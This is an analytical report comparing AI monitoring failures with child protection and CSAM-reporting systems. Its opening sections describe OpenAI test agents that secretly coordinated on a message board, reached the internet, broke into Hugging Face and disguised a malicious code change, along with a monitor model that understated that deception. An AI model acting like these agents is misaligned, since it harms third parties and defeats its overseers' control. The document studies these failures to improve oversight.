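In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, most of which it intended to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test would score them.

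The fullest outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. For what OpenAI's own staff noticed before and after that week, the main source is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

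| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began to leave messages for each other, and some reached the internet. | In late May one internal team saw both kinds of activity. |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an internal service to fail. | The security team closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. This also wiped the message board. |
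| 8 July | Agents set up a new board. | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests. |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents found Hugging Face passwords and broke into its systems. | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in. |
| 13 to 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests. |
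| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and announced its role. |

The late-May sighting is the closest match to Sara's case. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. One part of the company had information that would have explained what another part was seeing. That information did not reach the people who needed it, even though a single company controlled every step.

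The July team also seems to have dealt with the outage mainly as a security problem. It removed the access the agents had gained, which was a sensible response to an intrusion. But it did not know that agents had been cooperating without permission for weeks, so nobody treated this tendency as a reason to keep the tests closed. Within hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined.

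These explanations come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has fully checked them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the company's safeguards and its own investigation were outside the scope of the independent work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report, although the investigators say that no unmarked removal affected their conclusions. OpenAI has an interest in describing the incident as a problem it now understands. But its admission about late May is unflattering, which makes the admission more believable.

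### One transcript or thousands

The agents' transcripts included their written reasoning, and in many of them the agents said plainly what they had found. One wrote "There is a shared message board" and "We've found other agents!" Another called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized". This information was on record days before the alert of 19 July, but no one acted on it in time.

A reviewer might have discovered the board by reading a few transcripts. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have made up 4% of them, and someone who read 50 transcripts chosen at random would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one from the board. This would have taken real effort because the transcripts were extremely long, and one such transcript would not have shown how many agents were involved. But it would have shown that the agents were not isolated, which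 was the most important thing to know.

Other kinds of cooperation may be harder to recognise by examining agents one at a time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* worries that in future no single transcript will reveal such cooperation. An employee handling alerts from hundreds of agents will probably read summaries written by other AI models, and may never see the few lines that connect one agent to another.

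Counting events across all the agents can help with this. Suppose harmless agents leave a file in a shared folder in 1% of runs. A reviewer who saw one agent do this would be right to ignore it. But among 30,000 harmless agents, about 300 would do it, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 50. A total of 1,200 would clearly show that something had changed, even if no single case looked suspicious. The change could be innocent, such as a software update that makes more agents save their work there, so someone would still have to read a few transcripts.

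To find Van Rootselaar, the company would have had to connect the records of her two accounts. Counting would not have found her, because one person with two accounts makes no visible difference to a total. The two cases need different tools, and a company that says it monitors "across accounts" may have only one of them.

Someone also has to understand the combined record. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than three people could read in six days. They relied heavily on AI models to analyze them, using about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, examining all 30,000 agents in the example would cost about $9 million for one test.

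The AI models also read the relevant fact and missed its meaning, as hub staff did with Sara's bruises. In a footnote quoted on LessWrong, the investigators describe an agent that tried to make a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. The model analysing the transcript did not clearly report that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second model to check, it suggested that the first had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. The investigators found no specific evidence that either model had played down the deception on purpose. The mistake was observed during an investigation, not in a live monitoring system.

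OpenAI is now spending much more on monitors that read agents' reasoning. It used improved monitors to search old training runs and found that unauthorised communication had been increasing. The company had adjusted these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success is weak evidence that they would detect a different kind of misconduct.

### What it costs to join records

Joining the records of OpenAI's test agents would have cost money but had little effect on privacy, because the agents were working on the company's own tests. This kind of joint monitoring is the easiest to justify. Transcripts from agents working for customers, however, may contain a law firm's letters or a hospital's patient notes. A company could count events in these transcripts and open one only when the totals look wrong.

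Connecting individual people's accounts is much more intrusive, because the company has to collect or keep information that identifies them. Many people have good reasons for a separate account. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may want one that nobody can connect to her name. If the company loses or misuses her information, she could be in more danger than before.

The company will also connect the wrong people. Suppose it has 500 million users, and 1,000 of them are people it once banned for violence who have come back. A matching program that finds 900 of them, and wrongly connects one in 100,000 other users to a banned account, would produce about 5,900 matches, of which about 5,000 would be wrong. Closing every matched account would punish more than five innocent people for each returning user it caught.

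The Sara Sharif review recommends a more careful, two-stage way to join records. Surrey's hub would first check, for every notice of home education, whether anyone had previously raised a concern about the child. Staff would then ask the police only about children with such a history or an open case, so most home-educating families would avoid a police check.

An AI company could do something similar by using a match only when the monitor also flags the new account. If the monitor flags half of the matched returning users and 1% of the people wrongly matched, reviewers would see 450 correct matches and 50 wrong ones. They could compare each old file with the new conversation and correct most of the wrong matches before anyone was harmed. The company would miss the other 450 returning users it had matched, unless the monitor later flagged something they wrote.

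Sharing between companies is riskier, because one company's mistake could follow a person everywhere. A shared list of banned users might shut an innocent novelist out of every major chatbot, with no obvious place to appeal. Sharing the details of a particular incident is easier to justify. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and OpenAI had transcripts in which its agents described doing so. The companies could have compared this evidence without exchanging customer records, but four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

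## What happens where software already flags risks to children

Child protection already has two systems in which software flags a possible risk first and people then decide what to do. In the United States, technology companies scan for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find to a national clearinghouse, which forwards the reports to the police. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a program scores calls about children before staff decide whether to investigate. Both systems have handled real cases for years. They are closer to AI monitoring than the English cases, in which people did nearly all the checking.

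### One file's route to the police

On 27 January 2020 Ryan Maher, who lived in New York State, uploaded a file to his Google email account. A Google program calculated the file's hash, a string of characters that serves as a digital fingerprint. The hash matched that of an image a Google worker had identified as child sexual abuse. Google reported the file automatically the next day, and no employee opened it.

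Such reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established. Federal law requires companies to report any abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, and sometimes who the victim is, then sends the report to the right police force.

According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Maher* (2024), NCMEC did not open Maher's file either. It sent the file to the New York State Police almost seven weeks later, labelled as unconfirmed. Of the three organisations that handled the file, only the police looked at it. An investigator opened it, saw that it showed a young child, and in July asked a judge for a warrant to search Maher's email. Police eventually found about 4,000 illegal images and five videos.

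Google had told NCMEC that its report relied on a match. But the investigator did not mention this in her statement to the judge, and wrote only that Google had reported an image of child pornography. Victoria Climbié's diagnosis similarly lost its qualifications as colleagues passed it on. In the Google case, the omission did not mislead anyone about the image, because the investigator had looked at it herself.

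Companies differ in how often a person checks the files their software flags. According to a Fourth Circuit opinion on FindLaw, Google sometimes has a worker confirm a match before reporting it, and says in each report whether anyone opened the file. Yahoo's policy in a 2021 case was to have a person check every file.

### Who has to open the file first

The police may need a warrant to look at what software has flagged if nobody at the company has looked at it first. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. The police may repeat a company's search without a warrant, provided they go no further than the company did.

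In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, applied this rule to four images that Google had reported after an automated match. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened the images, but an officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant. The court held that the officer had gone further than Google because he learned what the pictures showed. It threw out Wilson's conviction and sent the case back to the lower court.

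The Second Circuit agreed in Maher's case that police needed a warrant, but it upheld his conviction because the officers had reasonably believed they didn't need one. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about the need for a warrant in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). Wisconsin's highest court also sided with the police in January, in a case about a file on Snapchat. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes that case.

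The courts disagree about how much Google knows about an image from a hash match. The Eleventh Circuit treats a hash as an accurate stand-in for the image, so an officer who opens the file learns nothing important that Google did not already know. The Second Circuit thought Google knew only that two strings of characters matched. A worker had seen an image in somebody else's account, but nobody had seen Maher's. Google had not kept the earlier image, so it could not describe how old the child was or what was happening.

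The warrant requirement is less of an obstacle than it may sound, because the Second Circuit accepted that a match may well be enough to get one. But a detective has to apply before knowing whether the file shows a child in immediate danger or an image that has circulated for twenty years. Writing applications takes time from other reports, and the detective has no good way to tell which to write first.

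Companies could avoid the problem by having someone look at every file before reporting it. In 2025 they reported 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos. At ten seconds per image and a minute per video, reviewing them would take about 520,000 hours, or roughly 350 full-time staff across the industry. The expense is small for companies of this size, but the staff would spend their days looking at abused children. They would also have a reason to glance at each file and move on, which might satisfy a court but would not be much of a check.

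The government has argued that users give up their rights when they accept terms that let a company inspect their files, but the Second Circuit rejected this argument. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blocker (2026) asked the Supreme Court in October to decide the question.

### What police could use

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) is the best outside study of the whole chain, though it is now partly out of date. It drew on dozens of interviews with technology companies, NCMEC and police, and found that the CyberTipline was enormously valuable and had led to the rescue of children, but that officers could not tell which reports to investigate first. Many companies left useful details out of their reports. NCMEC had trouble updating its technology, and the law discouraged it from opening files that nobody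 at the reporting company had viewed.

Tech Policy Press' *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024) describes progress on several of the study's recommendations within 100 days. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, also requires companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million. Much of that increase may come from the new requirement, so it is weak evidence that the crime has become more common.

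NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year. Members of the public made about 170,000 of them, and just over 300 companies sent the rest. Five companies accounted for more than three quarters of all reports. NCMEC identified about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, such as details of the user and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little, or if the image has already been shared many times. It counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to two million more reports than it received, and it does not explain why. If it double-counted the same share of each kind, about 81% of reports were referrals.

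Police could have used that share of the reports, but they acted on far fewer. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against treating the number of reports as the number of cases that police opened. About 1.9 million reports concerned users in an identifiable US state. Spread evenly over 50 states, this would be about 104 reports per state per day. More than a tenth of companies' reports did not contain enough information to show where the offence had happened.

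Police in New Mexico have described many of the tips they get from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, as "trash". *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the company's head of child safety policy blamed federal reporting law for the excess tips. His explanation is reasonable, because a company can be fined for failing to report but pays nothing for the hours police spend on a useless tip. AI companies that fear lawsuits over missed referrals have a similar incentive to report too much.

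### A million false alarms

In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024, and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and for months journalists and politicians assumed that these also concerned AI-generated images.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been checking material from the public web against a database of known abuse images before using it to train AI models. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), The Star's reprint of the story, quotes Amazon as saying that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false alarms. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) said that Amazon's reports lacked any detail that could help police find an offender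 or a victim.

People then checked the files. Of the 1,098,047 that Amazon had reported from AI training data in 2025, only 4,376 were abuse images, or one in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

An exact hash match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because even a small change to an image gives it a different hash. Companies also want to catch cropped or compressed copies, so many use methods that match similar images, and they have to set a threshold for how similar the images must be. In Maher's case, the lower court cited odds of one in nine quintillion that two files would share a hash by chance, but the Second Circuit noted that prosecutors had presented no evidence about the reliability of Google's method. Amazon's results show that an officer who reads the word "match" in a report needs to know what threshold produced it, though they do not show that Google's matches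 are unreliable.

Amazon's threshold was sensible for cleaning its training data. Amazon was scanning billions of files, so wrongly discarding a million harmless ones did little damage, while keeping one real abuse image could do a lot. The mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting. Removing a file is a mild response that needs little evidence, but Amazon needed more before asking somebody else to investigate a possible crime.

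If Amazon's staff had opened just 100 of the flagged files at random, they would have discovered the problem. There was a 67% chance that none of the 100 would have shown abuse, and almost certainly no more than three would have. NCMEC learned about the false alarms only in January 2026, so Amazon either had not made this check or had not told NCMEC the result.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC. Amazon's AI division had gone from about 84 reports a day to more than 2,000, and could have explained in a few sentences what they were. But NCMEC designed the reporting form, which had a single box marked "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for real images in training data and for users who had asked a chatbot for something illegal. NCMEC had known about this ambiguity for about a year. It replied that it was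 in the early stages of rebuilding its systems, but that companies would still choose how much to tell it. It added that Amazon had not even sent the files or their hashes.

Amazon was better able to fix the problem than NCMEC was. NCMEC could see that the reports were useless, and told Amazon so, but without the files it could not find out that they were also wrong. It also could not order Amazon to raise its threshold. NCMEC has to be careful about how it directs companies' searches, because a company that searches on the government's behalf, unlike one searching on its own initiative, may need a warrant.

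AI-related reports did still increase. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, with 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC now puts the total at more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. At least 182,000 of these concerned users who had made, possessed or tried to make abuse images with AI, or had used it on an existing image. In another 200,000 or so, the company had not explained how AI was involved. The reporting that AI-related tips surged was therefore right that they rose, but badly wrong about how much and why.

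NCMEC says that reports from Amazon's AI division and from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, improved considerably in early 2026. Amazon has also given NCMEC the web addresses of the 4,376 confirmed images. Those addresses could have helped NCMEC get the images taken down months earlier if they had not been mixed in with a million false alarms.

This is an observed failure in an AI company's own pipeline, although the monitor was scanning training data, not the behaviour of users or agents. The opposite happened to AR, whose detailed and mostly accurate warnings were repeatedly refused. Amazon's flags went through unopposed because no one at Amazon or NCMEC was looking at the files.

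### A score for each call

When someone calls Allegheny County's child protection line to report that a child is being neglected, a call screener records the allegation and looks up the family's history. The screener and a supervisor then decide whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate, or to screen it out. State law requires an investigation when the caller alleges serious abuse, so they have this discretion mainly over reports of neglect and less serious harm.

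Since August 2016 the county's screeners have had the help of a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20. The program uses public records about the children and adults named in the call, including earlier child protection cases, time in the county jail and treatment for mental illness or addiction. Its designers used past cases to estimate how strongly each kind of record predicts that a court will remove a child from home within two years. A score of 20 means the child's predicted risk is in the highest 5%.

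The program does not use what the caller said, so a family with many old records can get a high score after a trivial complaint, and a family the county has never dealt with can get a low score after an alarming one. The screener is there partly to take the caller's account into consideration.

Screeners can disagree with most scores on their own judgement. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision to screen the call out. The county does not show the score to the investigator who later visits the family. This is a form of blind review, but it is incomplete because the investigator knows that somebody considered the call worth a visit.

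### When the scores were wrong

For part of the tool's early use, a technical fault miscalculated some of its input data, and screeners, unaware of the fault, saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners began to take account of the tool's scores once the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. For example, if two calls both showed a score of 8 but one should have shown 16, screeners would tend to treat them differently.

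The study is unusually good evidence because it covers real decisions by experienced staff who did not know they were being tested. The experiments on deference to automated verdicts, by contrast, mostly used invented cases with no child at risk. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues treated the recalculated score as correct, though it is only a better prediction from the same records and may itself be wrong about a particular child. Screeners also did not correct every error. And the fault left the other sources they relied on intact, so the study cannot show how they would have done if the case history on their screens had been wrong as well.

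### Overrides and race

The records behind the scores cover some families more fully than others. Allegheny County's data includes treatment for depression at a public clinic but may not include treatment by a private therapist. Black families in the county are more likely than white families to have been reported before, so a program that learns from those reports can treat past suspicion as evidence of present danger.

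Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of screening decisions and interviewed staff. If the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children screened in would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. In the staff's actual decisions, the gap was nine points. Staff said they weighed the allegation itself and allowed for factors they thought raised scores unfairly.

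Staff could have narrowed the gap by ignoring Black children who needed help, so a smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better. The study's results on accuracy were less clear-cut. The study also makes its comparison with a policy the county never adopted, because the county always intended people to have the final say.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that racial disparities fell after the county introduced the tool. They compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and Stapleton compared staff who had the tool with the tool by itself. These seemingly opposite results can both be true if screeners and the tool make different mistakes. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped design the tool, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat the work.

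Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched screeners at work and interviewed them. The screeners had received little explanation of how the program reached its scores, so they developed their own theories from the cases they saw. They also felt some pressure from the organisation not to disagree with the scores too often. A county that tracks how often each screener overrides the score may discourage useful overrides.

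*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) criticised the tool for counting records that a parent can never remove, such as an old stay in jail. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county defended the tool and was still using it at the time.

### Why the screeners could correct the program

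Allegheny's screeners had information that the program lacked. They had heard or read the allegation, and could look up the family's records without relying on the score. A score that seemed too low for a caller's account of a hungry toddler was a warning. Amazon had not sent NCMEC's staff the files, so they had nothing to compare with Amazon's verdict and could not have identified any false alarms, however careful they were.

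The police in Maher's case did have independent information once they opened the file, but police have difficulty opening enough files. An investigator who receives a hundred new reports a day, some of which require a warrant before anyone can look at them, will leave many unread. Nobody will correct the wrong matches among these or act on the correct ones that concern a child in danger.

Screeners also had enough authority to act on their doubts. They needed a supervisor's agreement to reject the highest scores, but the supervisor was a colleague with access to the same case, and overriding the score was routine. By contrast, Hines, the social worker who accepted that Victoria Climbié's bruises were scabies, had a list of those bruises but felt unable to dispute a consultant's opinion. Independent information is therefore of limited use to someone who does not feel entitled to rely on it.

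The Allegheny findings weaken one prediction from the child protection reviews, that staff will usually treat an earlier layer's verdict as settled. They give much less reassurance that someone will take responsibility for a risk, because a screener and supervisor have to decide on each call. A CyberTipline report, by contrast, can pass from a company to NCMEC to a police force and stay there unread, even though all three have met their legal duties. No one has tested in either system whether people look less carefully because someone else will check later.

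A reviewer at an AI company could be in either position. One who has the access and time to read a user's whole conversation resembles an Allegheny screener. One who sees only a score and a few flagged lines is closer to NCMEC's staff with an Amazon report. This is an inference from the two systems, but a company could test it with little effort using De-Arteaga and colleagues' method. When engineers discover that a monitor has been producing wrong scores, they can calculate the correct ones and check whether reviewers had noticed the errors.

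## Which repairs have been tried and which carry over

De-Arteaga and colleagues could study Allegheny County's faulty scores because the county had kept both the scores and the screeners' decisions. Few of the repairs England has tried since Victoria Climbié's death have left such useful evidence. Governments there built a national database and then closed it, and made joint teams compulsory before anyone had measured the teams' effect on children.

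### A directory of every child

Laming's inquiry into Victoria's death led to ContactPoint, an online directory of all 11 million children in England, meant to tell a nurse or teacher who else was working with a child. Each entry gave the child's name, address, date of birth, parents, school and GP practice, and the government planned to add contact details for services such as social work. ContactPoint contained no case notes, so a doctor would still have had to phone another hospital to learn that it had suspected abuse.

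Eighteen councils in north-west England and two charities tried ContactPoint first. *ContactPoint Lessons Learned from the Early Adopter Phase* (2009), from DCSF, the government department then responsible for children and schools, includes some impressive examples. One mother had used different names for her child, so two areas between them had five separate identities for the child, and nobody had been worried enough about any of them. ContactPoint had grouped most of these names together. In another area, staff traced eight pupils who had been missing from education for over a year.

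The figures are weaker evidence. The trial areas trained 800 people, and about 112 answered a questionnaire. Roughly three quarters of those who answered expected the directory to help them in future, but they had only just begun to use it. DCSF also estimated that ContactPoint would save at least five million working hours a year. Family Law's *ContactPoint switched off* reports 400,000 expected users, so that is 12 or 13 hours each. The time would have been welcome, but the estimate is not evidence that children would be safer.

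ContactPoint also made matching errors. In some cases it linked a child's identities from before and after adoption, which could have helped a dangerous birth parent find the child. DCSF stopped updating the data while it fixed the problem.

In July 2010 a new government announced that it would close the directory, which had cost £224 million, according to The Independent. Loughton (2010), the children's minister, objected to a database of "millions of children's details, accessed by hundreds of thousands of practitioners" and argued that more than 90% of the children in it would never come into contact with children's services. According to The Register (2010), he was considering a smaller service that would tell practitioners whether someone in another area had worked with the same vulnerable child.

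Loughton's argument is strong if the aim is to find out whether another agency already knows a child, because a list of children known to services would be enough. It is weaker if the aim is to find children whom no service sees, because that requires a complete list. Even ContactPoint might not have listed Victoria, because two of its four national sources were birth registrations and the school census, and she was born abroad and did not go to school.

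The directory closed within a year of its national launch, before anyone had measured whether it protected children, so its closure doesn't show that it failed. A recent Welsh trial gives a better idea of what can go wrong. According to the Welsh Government's *Evaluation of the children missing education database pilot*, health boards and GPs in seven areas had to give the names, addresses and birth dates of local children to a database of children missing education. Schools Week reports that this did little at first to identify new cases, because the information was poor or late.

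### A duty to share and a number to match

Under the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, agencies keep their own records but must share information they consider relevant to a child's welfare if it may help another agency to safeguard the child, whether or not that agency has asked for it. The only general exception is when sharing the information would do the child more harm than withholding it. A government letter to local partnerships, *Letter to multi agency safeguarding arrangements on information sharing duty*, gave 30 September 2026 as the duty's start date.

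Agencies could already share most of this information, but the UK government's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act Policy Summary Notes* (2026) explain that practitioners often felt confident doing so only when they had serious concerns. A school nurse with a small worry might therefore keep it to herself, and nobody could combine it with other people's concerns. The Department for Education's draft guidance, *Information Sharing Duty* (2026), states that a case does not have to reach any legal threshold before agencies share information about it, and that they cannot withhold information just because a parent has not consented or might complain.

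The draft also covers children who may endanger others. Under the new duty, the council would probably have had to share AR's history with Presfield High School in 2022.

The duty would have made less difference to Sara Sharif in March 2023, when hub staff already had the files but no time to read them. It also applies only when the person holding a fact recognises that it is relevant. If it works, hubs will receive more information, which could leave their staff with even less time for each child. According to the Department for Education, the final guidance appeared on 10 September, so it is too early for results.

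The Act also lets ministers choose a single identifying number for each child, which agencies would have to include in their records. This could prevent errors like the one over Sara's old address if the council used the number to connect its systems. The department worked with Wigan council in 2025 on using NHS numbers and planned wider pilots from April 2026. The UK government's *Better care for children* describes the purpose of these pilots but gives no error rates or other results.

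In June 2026 the government had still not chosen the number. *The number in the clear*, a blog post (thomaster, 2026), reports an official target of autumn 2028. It also describes an earlier design that would have given each organisation a different version of a child's number, so that a thief could not easily match records stolen from two of them. The department apparently dropped this protection. AI companies that want to compare lists of banned users would face the same choice between easy matching and limiting the damage from a leak.

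### Teams that work together

Better records still leave open who must act on them. After the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel proposed that every area have a single child protection unit made up of social workers, police and health staff. Professional Social Work magazine's *Multi-agency child protection investigators in every local authority proposed by review* (2022) quotes the Panel's diagnosis that a child's story is "often held by multiple people in multiple places". It also quotes Ray Jones, a professor who thought the Panel had ignored years of cuts that, in his view, had left workers overwhelmed and focused on closing cases quickly to make room for new ones. Even if a joint team shared information perfectly, it could still be under that pressure.

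The 2026 Act makes joint teams compulsory. Each must include at least a social worker, someone from the police, a health professional and a person with experience in education. The government wants the duty to begin in 2027 and has committed £2.4 billion over three years to the wider programme.

The most recent evidence comes from the *Families first for children pathfinder Phase 2 implementation and process evaluation report* (Verian and National Children's Bureau, 2026). In March 2026 the researchers interviewed 19 senior leaders and 14 families in five of the ten areas piloting the reforms. Where joint teams were well established, leaders said they could get information from other agencies much faster. One said this used to take "a good few days". Other areas were still working out how the new team should fit with the hub and with strategy discussions.

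These findings are encouraging, but the evidence for them is weak. The leaders were describing their own reforms, and the researchers had not yet interviewed front-line staff. The government had chosen the first pilot areas partly because their services were already good, so struggling councils may not get the same results. Parliament passed the Act in April, although Verian and the National Children's Bureau expected no figures on children's outcomes before autumn 2026.

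The same Act contains a measure with much better evidence, the family group conference, in which relatives meet to make a plan for a child whom the council might otherwise take into care. The government's notes cite a randomised trial in which 59% of children whose families were referred for a conference later faced care proceedings, compared with 72% of the other children. Researchers can therefore sometimes run controlled tests in child protection, and the government could have tested joint teams by introducing them in different areas in random order.

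It is also unclear how far joint teams settle who owns a case. A "lead child protection practitioner" oversees decisions about significant harm but does not hold the case, while a "family help lead practitioner" remains responsible for supporting the family. Some areas were unsure how responsibility worked when staff suspected significant harm. Few people outside social care had taken on the family help role, partly because it was unclear who would be accountable.

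The government's notes state that the new duty "clarifies that all agencies are responsible for the protection of children". The council still leads formal enquiries, so responsibility for those is clear. But if nobody has decided which agency does what, the result could be the same as in AR's case.

### An owner for dangerous children

Fulford proposed that the second phase of the Southport Inquiry consider whether a single agency or structure should be responsible for children who pose a high risk to others. His terms of reference include judging the existing arrangements for violence-fixated people "across all arms of the state". There is no design yet for a single agency or structure, so it can't be evaluated.

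A single agency would have given Joanne Hodson's school a contact that could not pass responsibility for AR to another service. But it would also need a threshold for taking cases, and a child just below it could be worse off than now if everyone else saw dangerous children as that agency's job. The agency would still depend on schools, police and doctors for information. A cheaper alternative would be to name an existing body, such as the council or the police, as risk owner for each of these children and let it require assessments from the others. That might be enough, because the agencies in AR's case already had plenty of relevant skills between them.

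Mahmood told Parliament in April 2026 that Prevent now requires a senior official to approve the closure of cases involving repeat referrals, and that officials had reviewed old cases to check that staff had handled them properly. She did not say how many decisions had changed as a result. An AI company could easily copy both practices by requiring a manager's approval to dismiss a third flag on the same user and by rereading its closed cases whenever it lowered a threshold.

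### Answers, meetings and objections

Telling referrers what happened probably takes less work than any other repair. The policy statement *Multi-agency child protection teams* lists "regular feedback loops" among five conditions for good joint working. If Surrey's hub spent five minutes replying to each of its roughly 5,000 monthly contacts, it would need about 417 hours a month, or nearly three full-time staff. When the hub closed a case, the police officer or teacher who referred it would then find out while there was still time to object. An AI company's software could send its reviewers the same kind of information automatically.

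Compulsory strategy discussions take more staff time. If one in 50 of Surrey's contacts led to an extra discussion, and four people each spent two hours on it, the hub and its partners would need 800 more hours a month. Barnsley Council's *Working together to safeguard children 2026 summary changes* describes stronger national expectations for these discussions. But agencies may ignore the rule, as in Arthur's case, or meet without deciding who is responsible for the risk, as in AR's. A useful addition would be a rule that no meeting ends until someone has accepted that responsibility and set a date for the next decision.

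Staff also need a way to challenge a refusal. Hodson's objections went back to the workers who had made the decisions. A better procedure would send the objection to someone who had no part in the decision, set a deadline for a reply, and keep the case open until that person replied. One leader in the joint-team pilots said having partners present helped them work through disagreements. This is plausible, though colleagues who share an office may find it harder to contradict one another.

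Having a procedure for challenging decisions does not ensure that staff will use it. Swindon's reviews found that staff disagreed with decisions but did not formally challenge them. Agencies and AI companies could count how many challenges staff make and how many succeed. If a team of 50 reviewers made thousands of decisions in a year and nobody challenged any of them, reluctance to object would be a more likely explanation than every decision being right.

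### What AI companies and governments have promised

The AI repairs are newer than most of the English ones, and several are still only promises:

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts between OpenAI and Canadian police | Slow hand-offs | Company promise, February 2026 |
| Better detection of banned OpenAI users who return | Split records | Company promise, February 2026 |
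| Regular checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems | Thresholds set too high | Company promise, February 2026 |
| Shared alerts under the Paris Call | Companies unaware of each other's incidents | Voluntary agreement, November 2026 |
| Incident reports to California | Authorities unaware of serious incidents | Law in force since January 2026 |
| Incident reports to the EU's AI Office | Authorities unaware of serious incidents | Law in force since August 2025 |

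OpenAI made its three promises in the letter to Canadian ministers after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A direct contact should help an urgent referral reach the right police officer quickly, but it does not ensure that the officer accepts the case or tells OpenAI what happened. OpenAI could show whether the contacts work by publishing how many referrals it made, how many the police acknowledged and how long that took.

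O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, and that the system had missed Van Rootselaar's new account. In the letter, OpenAI promises to improve the system and concentrate on the most dangerous offenders, but sets no target or deadline. Outsiders will be unable to tell whether the new system is better unless they know how many returning users the old one caught.

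Six countries and ten companies signed a statement called the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They agreed to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. An alert might have helped OpenAI connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in sooner, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in publicly. OpenAI mainly needed someone whose job was to compare such news with its own agents' activity.

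California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. They have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow and mostly concerns catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control. A decision like OpenAI's in June 2025 to ban a user without calling the police would not normally count as an incident.

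The California law also requires the largest developers to let safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to tell those who report each month what the company has done. These updates are similar to the feedback referrers should get under English guidance, but with anonymity added. However, the law would probably not cover a reviewer worried about one violent user.

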